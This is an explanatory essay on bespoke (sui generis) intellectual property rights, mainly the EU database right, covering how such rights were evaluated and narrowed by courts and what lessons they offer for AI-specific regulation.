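# Lessons from Failed Bespoke Legal Rights for AI-Specific Regulation

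## What is a bespoke legal right, and what counts as failure?

A bespoke legal right is an exclusive right that a legislature writes for one technology or kind of product, outside the older law of patents and copyright. Lawyers call such a right *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind". The main examples cover new varieties of plants (an international convention of 1961), the layouts of semiconductor chips (United States, 1984) and databases (European Union, 1996). Each right lasts a limited number of years and lets its holder stop others from copying.

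These regimes matter for artificial intelligence because legislators are again writing separate law for a single technology. The earlier regimes' poor reputation is only partly fair, and calling them all failures leaves out most of what a lawmaker would want to know. Plant breeders use their right widely, chip designers hardly use theirs, and the first official review of the database right found no proven effect on the industry it was meant to help.

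### What the older law protects, and what it misses

Intellectual property is a collection of laws, each protecting something different. WIPO's *What is intellectual property?* (2020), an introductory booklet from the United Nations agency for the field, notes that these laws differ by type of property and by country. Their general outlines, though, look similar everywhere.

A patent protects an invention, such as a machine, a process or a chemical compound. The inventor must show that it is new and not obvious to a specialist, and must publish how it works. In return, nobody else may make or sell it for about twenty years, even if they invented it independently. Copyright protects original works of authorship. It arises without an application and lasts for decades, but it covers only the way a thing is expressed, not facts, ideas or technical function. Trade secret law protects valuable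 information for as long as its owner keeps it secret. It doesn't stop a rival from buying the product and taking it apart to work out the secret. A contract can forbid almost any kind of copying, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

A manufacturer builds a chip in layers, shining light through a patterned mask to shape each one, so the full set of masks amounts to a blueprint of the chip. *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* (Goldberg, 1993) explains why patents, copyright and secrecy did not securely protect chip layouts. Some layouts were inventive enough for a patent, but the industry believed that a great many were not. US copyright law covers the design of a useful object only where some feature of the design is separable from its use, and nothing in a chip layout is. Secrecy ended with the first sale, because anyone could then inspect the layout in the finished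 chip. In his signing statement, President Reagan put the cost of creating and marketing a chip at up to tens of millions of dollars and the cost of copying it at a tiny fraction of that (Reagan Library, 1984).

For databases, the problem was uneven protection. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) reports that every member state protected databases by copyright before 1996, but under different standards. Britain required only labour and expense (the "sweat of the brow" standard), while most continental countries required an intellectual creation. A complete and costly but unoriginal list of addresses could therefore be protected by copyright in London but not in Paris. The evidence at the time suggested that Britain had a marked advantage in producing databases, and the Commission considered the legal difference an obstacle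 to trade within the Community.

Plants posed a third problem because they reproduce themselves. A farmer who buys one bag of wheat seed can grow more seed from it, and secrecy offers little protection for a plant that grows in an open field. Patent law also fitted badly, because lawyers doubted that a breeder had invented a living thing or could describe it in writing well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

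### Why a separate right?

Congress could have widened copyright instead of creating a separate law, as it did for computer programs, which US law treats as literary works. The first chip bills, from 1979, took the same approach and would have classed mask works as pictorial or sculptural works despite their practical purpose.

Those bills failed, and the reasons Goldberg gives explain much of the appeal of bespoke law. The drafters wanted a weak right that would last ten years and leave rivals free to take chips apart and learn from them. Copyright lasted far longer and had no such exception. Each limit they added made mask works less like other copyrighted works, until later drafts had a new category of work with its own bundle of rights, and it was unclear which provisions of the general statute applied to it. Congress then protected mask works outside copyright, in a separate statute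 where it could set the term and exceptions to suit one industry without affecting anyone else's rights. Senator Patrick Leahy (1984) said the difficulty was finding a line between protection too weak to keep the country competitive and protection so broad that it stopped others from using common know-how.

Europe reached the same conclusion by a different argument. The Commission wanted a single European standard of originality for copyright in databases. That standard would leave unoriginal but expensive databases unprotected, so a new right had to cover them. The new right also goes further than copyright in one respect. Copyright in a database covers the selection and arrangement of the contents, whereas the database right lets the maker stop others from taking a substantial part of the contents themselves.

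Creating a right separate from copyright has disadvantages. Treaties that most countries joined long ago protect copyright abroad, but a new kind of right starts with no such treaties, so each country has to negotiate for protection elsewhere. A bespoke statute must also define the technology it covers, and that definition stays fixed while the technology changes.

The resulting regimes differ more than their common label suggests.

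| | Plant variety right | US mask work right | EU database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1961 (international convention, last revised in 1991) | 1984 | 1996 |
| Object protected | A new plant variety | The layered layout of a semiconductor chip, if original | Substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents |
| Length | At least 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines, under the 1991 text | 10 years | 15 years, with a new term after substantial new investment |
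| Registration | Yes, after official tests | Yes, within two years of first commercial use | No |
| Stated aim | Encourage the breeding of new varieties | Protect mask works against unauthorized duplication | Harmonise national laws, stimulate investment, and balance the interests of makers and users |

Some of the aims in the bottom row are easier to test than others. The House Judiciary Committee's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984), the report that accompanied the chip bill, states that the bill's purpose was to stop unauthorized duplication. By that standard, the law might count as a success if the duplication stopped, even if it led to no additional chips. The database right had to produce more investment, which is much harder to show.

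### Four kinds of failure

A regime can fail because nobody uses it. The people it was written for do not register, license or sue, and they behave as they would have without it. This wastes legislative effort but is otherwise close to harmless.

A bespoke right can fail even when people use it. Owners assert the right, lawyers argue over it and licensees pay, yet investment and output are the same as they would have been without it. This is worse than disuse because somebody bears the cost of this activity and the public gets nothing.

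Some regimes may do harm, because an exclusive right over information can keep out competitors and researchers who would have made good use of it. The drafters of the database right saw this danger, and the directive requires the Commission to check periodically whether the right has interfered with free competition.

Finally, a regime that was sensible when it began can become outdated as technology changes. The US chip statute covers products built on "a piece of semiconductor material". Goldberg points out that by 1991 researchers had made fast transistors from thin silicon grown on an insulator. Such chips might have fallen outside the definition even though they did the same job.

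A regime can fail in several of these ways, at different times or for different people, so any assessment of it must include a date and a named group of users.

Low usage does not by itself show that a legal right has failed, because a right can work without anyone invoking it. If a would-be copier holds back because the owner could sue, there is no lawsuit to count. Lawsuits would be rare if the right deterred copying perfectly, but also if it were worthless or if copying had become unprofitable for reasons unrelated to law. Goldberg reports a common view in the chip industry that owners rarely sued because the exception for taking chips apart was so generous. He finds this view telling but concedes that it is difficult to prove.

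Registrations are somewhat better evidence, at least where the right depends on them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, the text of the chip statute, provides that protection begins with the first commercial use of the layout but ends if the owner does not apply for registration within two years. An owner cannot sue without first applying. If nobody registers a chip, the statute cannot deter copying of it after those two years, so an empty register is stronger evidence than an empty court docket. It is still not conclusive, because Goldberg notes that the capacity of memory chips was growing fourfold every three years, so two years of protection without registration could cover much of a product's profitable life. The database right has no register, so the remaining evidence is lawsuits, licences and what firms say in surveys.

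High take-up is no proof of success either. Firms may file for a cheap right out of habit, or because their rivals do.

### How an evaluator would decide

The European Commission's 2021 guidelines on better regulation require every evaluation of an existing EU law to cover at least five criteria. An earlier paper, European Commission (2013), put these criteria as plain questions. For the database right, the answers are roughly as follows.

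- Effectiveness: did the law meet its objectives? The 2018 evaluation asked whether the directive had removed the differences between national laws, stimulated investment in databases and kept a fair balance between makers and users.
- Efficiency: were the costs justified by the results? For databases these include the cost of legal uncertainty about what the right covers.
- Relevance: does the law still answer a current need? The evaluators had to consider data that machines generate automatically, which was hardly on anyone's mind in 1996.
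- Coherence: does the law fit with other laws? A database right can pull against rules that open up public-sector data, and it overlaps with the protection of trade secrets.
- EU added value: did acting at European level achieve more than member states would have achieved alone?

The four kinds of failure fall under different criteria on this list. Disuse and lack of effect are mostly failures of effectiveness. Harm is a failure of efficiency if the evaluator counts losses to people who don't hold the right. A regime that technology has overtaken fails on relevance, even if it worked very well in the past.

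Evaluators get much of their evidence from consultations, but according to the guidelines, respondents to public consultations choose to take part and are not representative. For an exclusive right, this probably skews the evidence toward the views of owners. Companies that own databases know the right affects them and have reason to respond, while someone who gave up on a product because they couldn't get the data may never hear of the consultation.

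Causation is harder to establish. The guidelines define success by comparing what legislators expected with what happened, but they also call for an explanation of why it happened and, if possible, of how much of the change the law caused. Working out the law's share requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the law. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the British government's impact assessments, describes the counterfactual as the consequences of no change in policy.

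In an invented country, firms publish 1,000 new databases in the year before a database right comes into force, and 1,300 a year five years later. Over the same five years, output grows by 25 per cent in similar countries with no such right. The country would then probably have reached 1,250 without the law, so the law's effect is 50 extra databases a year, not the 300 its supporters will cite. If output elsewhere had grown by 40 per cent, the counterfactual would be 1,400, and the country would have 100 fewer new databases a year because of the law, even though output rose.

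The 1,250 and the 1,400 are estimates rather than observed figures, and they are only as good as the claim that the other countries are similar. For this reason, RPC (2020) advises that a counterfactual need not be a single state of the world and that analysts should try several. If the plausible range in the example runs from 1,250 to 1,350, the effect lies between a gain of 50 and a loss of 50. The evaluator can then say only that the law has no proven effect, which is weaker than saying it had none. The Commission's first review of the database right, in 2005, likewise found no proven effect, positive or negative, on the growth of the industry.

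The same RPC paper distinguishes the counterfactual from other baselines, such as a second policy that the government might have chosen. This second comparison matters for bespoke rights because a right can be better than nothing and still be the wrong choice. Suppose that a modest amendment to copyright would have brought the invented country to 1,290 databases a year. The bespoke right still adds 50 compared with doing nothing, but only 10 compared with the amendment. To gain those 10, the country has taken on a new body of law that courts must interpret and foreign governments may not recognise.

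### Where AI rules fit

An AI-specific instrument is a law, right, duty or official standard that applies to something because it is an AI system, an AI model or the output of one. General law, such as contract, copyright, product liability or consumer protection, applies regardless of the technology. If a chatbot misleads a customer about a refund, consumer law may already deal with it, even if the statute doesn't contain the word "AI".

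A few AI-specific instruments grant rights, but most impose duties. An early precursor of the first type is the British rule of 1988 that gave copyright in computer-generated works with no human author. The EU's AI Act of 2024, an example of the second, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and keep technical documentation. Duties bind even people who would rather not have them, so take-up means something different for duties than for rights.

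The question of whether existing law leaves a gap applies more directly to AI. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) states that future legislation should fill genuine gaps rather than restate existing law, and that sector-specific rules should complement or replace general ones rather than duplicate them. Advocates of chip protection had to show what patents, copyright and secrecy each left unprotected before a separate statute made sense. On the Commission's principle, advocates of an AI rule must do the same for a longer list of existing laws.

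## Did the EU database right lead to more databases?

Nobody has been able to show that the EU database right led to more databases. The European Commission studied the question in 2005 and 2018 and found no proven effect on the number of databases Europe produces either time. An independent researcher found only a brief increase in new European firms in 1998. They all worked with poor data, so they could have missed a small effect, good or bad.

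### What the right covers

Article 7 of the Database Directive gives the right to the maker of a database who has made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. A database here means a systematically arranged collection of independent items that users can look up individually. The investment can be money, equipment or human effort, but court rulings in 2004 excluded spending on creating the data. Some national courts have counted small investments as substantial. The European Commission reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an investment of €4,000, and that a court in Rome accepted the work of entering, revising and standardising 4,000 records.

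The maker can forbid extraction and re-utilisation of the database's contents. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, for instance by downloading them to one's own server. Re-utilisation means making them available to the public, whether by selling copies, renting them out or putting them online. The right covers only the whole database or a substantial part of it. National courts have set the threshold for a substantial part anywhere between 20 and 50 per cent of the contents. A smaller part can be substantial if a large share of the investment went into it, but its value to the copier is irrelevant. Anyone may take an insubstantial part, as long as they don't do so repeatedly and systematically.

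Suppose a firm pays staff to telephone 50,000 hotels and check their details. A rival may collect the same details by telephoning the hotels itself, but it infringes the right if it copies 30,000 of the entries, even if it rearranges them in a way that would avoid a copyright claim. A paying subscriber may reuse 20 entries for any purpose, and a contract can't prevent this. The directive allows but does not require member states to add a few exceptions, such as extraction to illustrate teaching or research.

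The 15-year term restarts whenever a change to the contents amounts to a substantial new investment. Protection has therefore expired for a CD-ROM released in 1998 and never changed, while a constantly revised online database may stay protected forever. User groups object to this, and database producers approve.

Makers don't have to register, which keeps the right cheap to hold but means that nobody knows how many databases it covers.

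### The American comparison

The Commission wanted the directive to draw investment into European databases as well as make the law uniform. When it proposed the directive in 1992, Europe produced 15 per cent of commercial CD-ROM titles and the United States 56 per cent, a gap the new right was supposed to narrow. According to *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive*, a Green Paper of 1988 had already devoted a chapter to databases, at a time when the main worry was digital copying.

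The United States never adopted such a right, though members of Congress introduced several bills. Lawmakers thought that existing law protected databases well enough and worried about creating an indirect property right in data. The directive also excluded American producers with no base in Europe, since a foreign maker qualifies only if its own country offers comparable protection. Only one of the two large database industries therefore had the right. If the right worked as its drafters hoped, the European industry should have grown relative to the American one.

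Without a register, the evaluators counted databases using the Gale Directory of Databases, a reference work that has tracked the industry worldwide since the 1970s. The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), the first of the two evaluations, gives 3,092 European entries for 1998 and 3,095 for 2004. The number rose to 4,085 in between. *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* (2008), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, reproduces the evaluators' figures for shares of world production. The last column of the table divides the American figure by the European one.

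| Year | European entries | European share | American share | American databases per European one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | 22% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 1998 | 3,092 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 4,085 | 34% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 2002 | – | 33% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 2004 | 3,095 | 24% | 72% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 4,684 | – | – (14,604 entries) | 3.1 |

The 2005 evaluators described this as a decline, from nearly one European database for every two American ones in 1996 to one for every three in 2004. But their own shares for 1996, 22 per cent for Europe and 69 per cent for North America, already give a ratio of about one to three, and the ratio came close to one to two only in 2001. Canada would have had to produce more than a third of all North American databases to explain the difference. Going by the shares, Europe narrowed the gap considerably between 1996 and 2001, but by 2004 it was about as wide as it had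 been before the directive.

The evaluators also wrote that the new right "appears to have had the opposite effect", and noted that entries dropped just as most of the 15 member states had implemented the directive in 2001. The dates don't support this very well. Nine of the 15, including Britain, Germany and France, had passed their laws by the end of 1998. Ireland and Luxembourg were the last, in 2001, and the directory did not report significant numbers for either. In the countries with significant numbers, both the rise up to 2001 and the fall afterwards took place largely under the new right, so blaming it for the fall would also mean crediting it with the rise.

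The same problem arises after 2004. European entries rose steeply until 2008, starting at about the time the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed the right. The 2018 evaluators attributed the rise to publishers putting traditional databases online, but a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that a weaker right produced more databases.

### How much the comparison can prove

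Comparing Europe before and after the law doesn't separate the law's effect from that of everything else that changed. The American figures are a rough counterfactual, if the same technology and business cycle affected both industries.

From 2004 to 2013, European entries grew by 51 per cent, from 3,095 to 4,684. Entries from the United States, which doesn't have the right, appear to have grown at least as fast. If the 3,095 entries made up Europe's 24 per cent share in 2004, the United States had roughly 9,300 that year, and its 14,604 entries in 2013 represent growth of about 57 per cent (between 53 and 62 per cent, because the Commission rounded the shares). Europe also had the right throughout this period, so the growth can't measure the effect of introducing it.

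The comparison is good evidence against a large and lasting effect. The boom the drafters hoped for should have narrowed the gap and kept it narrow, unless something else was holding Europe back. But the comparison can't detect a small effect. If the right raised the number of European databases by 5 per cent, then without it Europe would have had about 4,460 entries in 2013 instead of 4,684, and the ratio would have been 3.3 instead of 3.1. Nobody could detect a difference that small in a ratio that moved from 1.9 to 3.0 in two years.

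The United States is also an imperfect stand-in for a Europe without the right. American producers sell in English to a huge home market. They can also obtain the European right by setting up an EU company with a genuine and continuing link to a member state's economy, although there was no mass move to Europe.

A comparison within Europe is also suggestive. The directive gave Britain the least new protection, because British copyright already covered databases that were expensive to make but unoriginal. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, has described how that older protection gradually disappeared across Europe, along with the Nordic rule that protected catalogues. Britain therefore replaced one form of protection with another, while France and Germany gained a new one. If the right stimulated production, it should have done so mainly on the Continent. Yet British production showed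 a net increase between 1996 and 2004, and Britain remained Europe's largest producer. The 2005 evaluators suggested that a mature industry and the English language might explain this. That is plausible, and it suggests that such factors could outweigh any effect of the right.

### What the directory misses

All of these figures depend on Gale, which counts titles. A small specialist list and a giant legal archive each add one to the total, so the count doesn't measure investment, which the directive was meant to increase. The count can even fall while investment rises. Around 2001, publishers were replacing separate CD-ROMs and dedicated online services with portals that gave access to many databases at once. A publisher who merged ten products into one portal might have spent more than ever and still had fewer entries. This may explain some of the fall from 4,085 to 3,095.

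The increase from 3,095 to 4,684 may also not compare exactly the same countries, because the earlier figures cover "Western Europe", which the directory never defined, while the 2018 evaluation charted the 15 older member states. The directory also leaves out most of the data that companies now hold. In the Commission's 2017 consultation, 93 per cent of owners reported that both their content and the number of databases they produced had grown over the previous ten years, although Gale shows a decline from 2011 to 2013.

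The Commission admitted these weaknesses and asked the industry for better statistics, but nobody had any. Researchers can count registered patents and see who holds them, but the database right has no register, so they can't tell which of the 4,684 entries had protection. In *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, the contractor's report behind the second evaluation, Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018) raised the idea of requiring registration to confine the right to makers who want it. A register would also have let the next evaluator count the protected databases.

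One independent study made better use of the same directory. Stephen Maurer, working for the Canadian government department Industry Canada, followed 1,164 database providers in Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the United States from 1993 to 2001, and interviewed officials, lawyers, scholars and executives. According to the summary of his results in *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001), the new national laws brought a one-time boost in database production and in the number of firms entering the industry, but growth returned to its earlier rate from 1999.

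This jump is the best evidence that the right had any effect. It began when the laws came into force, and it appeared in all three European countries but not in the United States. Some firms may have delayed launches until the law was in place, so the jump may include projects that would have launched anyway.

Even so, a short burst of new firms can have a lasting effect. The 2008 law journal article concludes from Maurer's figures that the directive had no long-term effect, but acknowledges in a footnote that he counted firms entering the market, not firms in business. Suppose 40 extra firms start up in 1998 and all survive. The industry is then 40 firms larger in every later year, even after the number of new firms returns to normal. The European total had returned to its 1998 level by 2004, which suggests that the gain didn't last, subject to the doubts about portals. Maurer advised Canada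 to wait until the results of Europe's experiment were clearer. He also thought early court decisions had given too much protection to telephone directories and event schedules, and had made it harder to combine data from different sources.

### What the makers said

Because the counts were so weak, both evaluations relied heavily on asking people. In 2005 the Commission surveyed 500 database producers in Western Europe and received 101 replies, almost a third of them from Britain. A quarter of the respondents had never heard of the right. Of those who had, 80 per cent felt protected or well protected by it. This group made up 60 per cent of all respondents. *EU Database Protection Directive Under Review* (2005), a legal news item published two days after the evaluation, reports that most respondents thought the right had helped Europe catch up with American investment, but most also thought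 it had done little for the industry's global competitiveness.

The Commission then invited comments and received 55 submissions, 31 of them from database producers. Opponents of the right fairly criticized the survey for relying on the industry's own answers, and supporters were also fair in calling the Gale figures inconclusive.

The 2018 evaluation consulted more widely. A public consultation drew 113 replies. The contractor also ran an online survey with 171 responses, held 19 interviews with legal experts and with owners and users of databases, and hosted a workshop in Brussels for 25 organisations. Fisher and colleagues put the number of survey responses at 237, a difference neither document explains, and warn that the sample isn't representative. The consultation sample wasn't representative either. Sixty-seven of the 113 respondents owned databases, no consumer organisation or national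 government replied, and six transport associations sent identical answers.

The consultation and the survey seem to give conflicting results. In the consultation, 50.8 per cent of owners said the right had encouraged investment in advanced data processing or stimulated the production of databases. In the survey, most makers said the directive had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or verifying its contents.

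Both can be true, because the questions were different. An owner may believe that a law encourages investment across the industry while knowing that it made no difference to the firm's own budget. The survey answers deserve more weight because makers know why they invested but can only guess about everyone else. They also have an interest in keeping the right, which gives them little reason to play down its influence on them. Still, a right can raise total investment by making a few doubtful projects worthwhile, even if the great majority of projects would have gone ahead without it. The sample was too small and self-selected to show whether there were such projects or how large they were.

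### Protection against strangers

Publishers also defend the right on the grounds that it works against anyone, whereas a contract binds only the customer who signs it. This argument doesn't depend on statistics about database production. If a bank subscribes to a directory of companies, the publisher can sue the bank for reselling the contents. But if a stranger uses software to copy the directory from the publisher's website (known as scraping), there may be no contract to enforce.

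The right can be powerful against a competing service. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of a search site for second-hand cars in its dispute with a meta-search engine, which sent its users' queries to such sites and displayed links to the results. The court ruled this way because the meta-search engine came close to being a parasitic competing product. In the contractor's 2017 survey, 32 per cent of database makers reported high or moderate benefits from protection against third parties, and 42 per cent reported such benefits from greater legal clarity.

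This is a real benefit, but it differs from the one the directive promised. The experts the contractor consulted said that licence agreements generally ignore the right and that it matters mostly once a dispute has begun. If a publisher would have built the database anyway, winning a case against a scraper makes the publisher richer but doesn't give the public another database. The public may also lose any useful service the scraper offered. The right is worth having on economic grounds only if, without it, the fear of copying would have kept some databases from being made.

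The 2018 evaluators doubted that the right had led to more databases, because the protection makers already had, especially through contracts, could be giving them enough incentive. More than half of the owners in the consultation said they always used contract terms to control copying, as did 79 per cent of publishers. Many also used passwords, encryption and other technical barriers. The product itself can also offer some protection, according to the 2008 law journal article. LEXIS and WESTLAW, two American legal databases, contain the same public-domain material, but each attracts customers with its own search software, so someone who copied only the raw text would get just part of what people pay for.

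None of this fully answers the publishers, because contracts don't bind third parties and technical barriers can fail. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) also describes the right's costs and benefits as moderate, with the benefits apparently larger. Among users with an opinion, however, 63.5 per cent thought that the costs outweighed the benefits, and only 19 per cent thought the opposite. But when asked what stood in the way of using a database, users were more worried about prices and contract terms than about the right.

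The American experience suggests that copying by strangers would not deter much investment. American publishers face the same scrapers without a database right and rely on contracts and technical barriers. In 2013 the directory still listed three American databases for every European one.

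## Why was the EU database right narrowed but never repealed?

The EU database right has lasted thirty years mainly because judges narrowed it before it could do much damage. In 2004 the Court of Justice removed the claims most likely to create monopolies. Few people objected to what remained strongly enough to campaign against it, while publishers wanted to keep it and officials valued a single rule across Europe. Repeal would also have been awkward because by then every member state had written the right into its own law.

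### Creating a list and collecting one

The British Horseracing Board (BHB) organised British racing and owned a large database of horses, trainers, jockeys and fixtures. The Court of Appeal's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005) traces the database to 1985, when the company Weatherbys began compiling it for the Jockey Club. In 2000 BHB sued the bookmaker William Hill for publishing information about the day's races on its betting website. William Hill had obtained this information indirectly, from newspapers and from a subscription service, which in turn got it from BHB.

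In three other cases, a company called Fixtures Marketing sued betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece that used football fixture lists without paying. Fixtures Marketing sold foreign licences for the lists, which covered about 2,000 matches a season in the top English and Scottish leagues.

All four cases depended on what the directive means by investment in "obtaining" the contents of a database. The European Court of Justice (2004) explained in its press release on the rulings that money spent finding and collecting existing material counts, but money spent creating material does not.

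Suppose a racing body spends £1 million a year taking entries, checking each horse and jockey, and settling who will run in which race. None of that money counts towards the database right, because it goes into creating the list of runners rather than collecting existing information. A publisher then spends £200,000 gathering such lists from a dozen countries, checking them for errors and combining them in one searchable service. All of that money counts, so the publisher can have a right in its collection even though it spent only a fifth as much.

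BHB had hoped its checks would count as "verification", which can also qualify a database for protection under the directive. The Court disagreed because BHB checked the horse, owner and jockey before listing a horse, so those checks were part of creating the list.

Under these rulings, an organisation that creates its own data can still qualify for the right if it shows a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting the data, separate from the cost of creating them. The football leagues could not show this. Nobody disputed that BHB's database as a whole was protected, but BHB lost because it had made no separate investment in the particular details William Hill used, so they were not a substantial part of the database. BHB also complained that William Hill repeatedly took small amounts, for every race. The directive forbids this only where the small amounts could add up to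 a substantial part, and the European Court of Justice found that they could not.

The ruling ruined a licensing plan that BHB had valued at £100 million a year, according to *Should Europe repeal its database law*, a 2005 news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Pinsent Masons also reported that when the English Court of Appeal applied the ruling in July 2005, BHB's chairman complained that the judgment had "neutered" most existing databases.

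### Why reviewers welcomed the rulings

A "spin-off" database is one that arises as a by-product of an organisation's main business. Fixture lists are the standard example. In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission took the view that the same reasoning excludes most company websites and most raw data from machines from the database right.

The evaluators thought this made economic sense. A football league has to schedule its matches to have a season, so it will produce a fixture list whether or not the law gives it a right over the list. Leagues kept producing them after 2004. The league is also the only source of its upcoming fixtures, whereas anyone can compile a rival hotel directory by telephoning the hotels. An exclusive right over fixture lists would therefore have given the league power over every business that needs the dates.

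The drafters of the directive had seen this danger but then removed their main safeguard against it. The Commission's first draft, in 1992, included compulsory licences, which would have obliged owners to license their data in some circumstances. The copyright scholar Caterina Sganga recounts in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases* that the national governments in the Council dropped these licences and relied on a short list of exceptions instead. The 2004 rulings restored much of the lost protection by other means. For created data, they went further than a compulsory licence would have, because the bookmaker normally pays nothing.

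It is harder to prove that the rulings prevented monopolies. The evaluators found no significant case of the right blocking access to data, which they credited to both the rulings and the widespread use of contracts. But they could not observe what would have happened if the cases had gone the other way. The best evidence is BHB's plan to collect £100 million a year for information that customers could not get independently.

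Publishers who collect data from others lost little. In the Commission's 2005 survey, 43 per cent of respondents expected their own protection to stay the same or improve after the rulings, and 36 per cent expected it to weaken or disappear. Twelve years later, 35 per cent of those who answered the public consultation thought the case law had been good for the scope of protection, and 34 per cent thought it had been bad. Sports organisations wanted legislators to bring created data back within the right, while the betting industry supported the rulings.

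The boundary is also less clear than the racing example suggests. In 2013 an English court accepted a database right in live football data such as goals, passes and fouls. A goal happens whether or not anyone writes it down, so paying people to record it counts as collecting data. Yet German sports organisations told the Commission's contractor that the 2004 distinction prevented them from claiming similar data.

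### Contracts and search engines

A database's owner can restrict its use by contract more easily when the directive does not protect it. Ryanair's website was a spin-off database, filled with the airline's own flights and prices. PR Aviation ran a price comparison site that took data from it, although users of Ryanair's site had to accept terms forbidding automated copying for commercial purposes. PR Aviation argued that the directive lets a lawful user reuse small parts of a database whatever the contract says. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that this right to reuse exists only for databases that the directive protects. If the directive did not protect Ryanair's database, EU database law left Ryanair free to impose any terms that national law allowed.

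Losing the right can therefore leave an owner freer to restrict subscribers. The hotel directory's publisher can't forbid a subscriber to reuse 20 entries if the directory qualifies for protection, but it can forbid the reuse of even one if the directory doesn't qualify.

Database owners outside the directive can write stricter contract terms, but this advantage is smaller in practice than it looks. A contract binds only those who agree to it, and national courts may refuse to enforce one, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2016 in a case about terms printed in a database manual. The European Commission also points out that EU law against breaking passwords and other technical locks covers only protected databases. Owners outside the directive therefore get less legal help against someone who breaks in.

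The Court added another limit to the right in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). CV-Online ran a website of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that indexed such sites and linked users to the original advertisements. The Court accepted that this could amount to extraction and re-utilisation, but held that a database owner can stop it only if it endangers the owner's chance of earning back its investment through the normal operation of the database. National courts must also weigh the interests of users and competitors.

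Under this test, copying a substantial part of a database is no longer enough to infringe the right. A job site that charges employers for advertisements may gain from a search engine that sends it more applicants. It has a much stronger case against a rival that copies the advertisements and sells employers space beside them. The test partly returns the right to its origins. According to Sganga, the 1992 draft referred to "unfair" extraction, an idea derived from unfair competition law, and the European Parliament changed the word to "unauthorised".

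### When machines began to produce the data

The drafters had in mind products like a company catalogue on a CD-ROM, which somebody compiled, finished and sold. A modern car constantly records its speed, position and engine state, and it isn't obvious whether the manufacturer is creating those data or collecting them.

Most lawyers read the 2004 rulings as excluding machine-recorded data, but in 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a motorway toll company's claim to the right in data its machines had recorded about vehicles on the road. The court treated the journeys as existing facts that the company had paid to record, and it also counted the money spent on processing the data with software. It could equally have treated the data as a by-product of charging tolls, which would have left the company with no right. The 2004 rulings had also given less guidance on verification and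 presentation, on which firms with large amounts of sensor data spend heavily.

If other courts had followed the German reasoning, a carmaker might have acquired a right in the data from every car it sold. Independent garages need that data to compete with the carmaker's own workshops. The carmaker could also have renewed its 15-year term indefinitely, because the cars keep adding data to the database.

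In 2017 the Commission considered going further, and raised the possibility of a "data producer's right" over non-personal or anonymised data in a policy paper on the data economy. The main aim was to make data easier to trade rather than to encourage people to make databases, on the theory that a clear owner can sell to whoever values the data most. Husovec (2020), in *The fundamental right to property and the protection of investment*, reports that carmakers were asking for such a right.

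It was unclear who would count as the producer under the proposal. The data from a leased lorry could belong to the lorry's manufacturer, the sensor maker, the leasing company or the haulage firm. The database right gives ownership to whoever took the investment risk, and the 2018 evaluators doubted that this was the best rule for a digital economy. Husovec adds that there was little evidence that too little data was being produced, which is the problem that would normally justify a new right as an incentive.

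The Commission never turned the idea into a bill. From 2018 its policy focused on access to data instead of ownership. In its work programme for 2021, it announced that it would review the database directive alongside a new Data Act, with a focus on its plans for sharing machine-generated data. The review, for which the Commission published its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022), led to one article in the Data Act.

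### Article 43 and the Digital Omnibus

The Data Act of 2023, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. For example, a farmer can have the data from her tractor sent to an independent mechanic. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service that the Act covers. The manufacturer therefore can't refuse the farmer's request by claiming a database right.

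The article makes the right unavailable whether a tractor creates its data or collects it, so that question does not have to be answered. The Act's preamble presents this as a clarification, on the grounds that such databases do not qualify for the right anyway. That wording was convenient because owners are not owed compensation for losing a right they never had. But the German toll case suggests that some databases of machine data did qualify, at least in Germany.

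Other laws narrowed the right further. The 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, which also apply to the database right. The Open Data Directive of the same year stops public bodies from using the right to block the reuse of information they must make available. The database directive itself kept its basic design.

In 2026 EU legislators are negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to fold several data laws, including the Open Data Directive, into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, explains changes to the Data Act's rules on trade secrets, government access to company data in emergencies, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. None of these changes alters Article 43. The article is also not among the main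 points of the European Parliament's June draft report, as summarised in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The trade secret change could still reduce what Article 43 achieves. Manufacturers can already refuse to disclose trade secrets if they show that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Council of the EU's text would add a second ground for refusal: a high risk that the secrets would reach companies in countries with weaker protection. A manufacturer could then lawfully withhold some data even with no database right in that data.

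### Four options and no decision

The Commission came closest to repeal in December 2005, when its first evaluation set out four options, whose consequences Pinsent Masons described.

| Option in 2005 | What would have followed |
|---|---|
| Repeal the whole directive | Countries could return to their old laws, including the British "sweat of the brow" standard and the Nordic catalogue rule |
| Withdraw only the database right | The common copyright standard for original databases would stay, but Britain and Ireland would again protect unoriginal ones by copyright, and other countries might use unfair competition law |
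| Amend the right | Legislators would clarify what it covers |
| Change nothing | The courts would go on interpreting the text |

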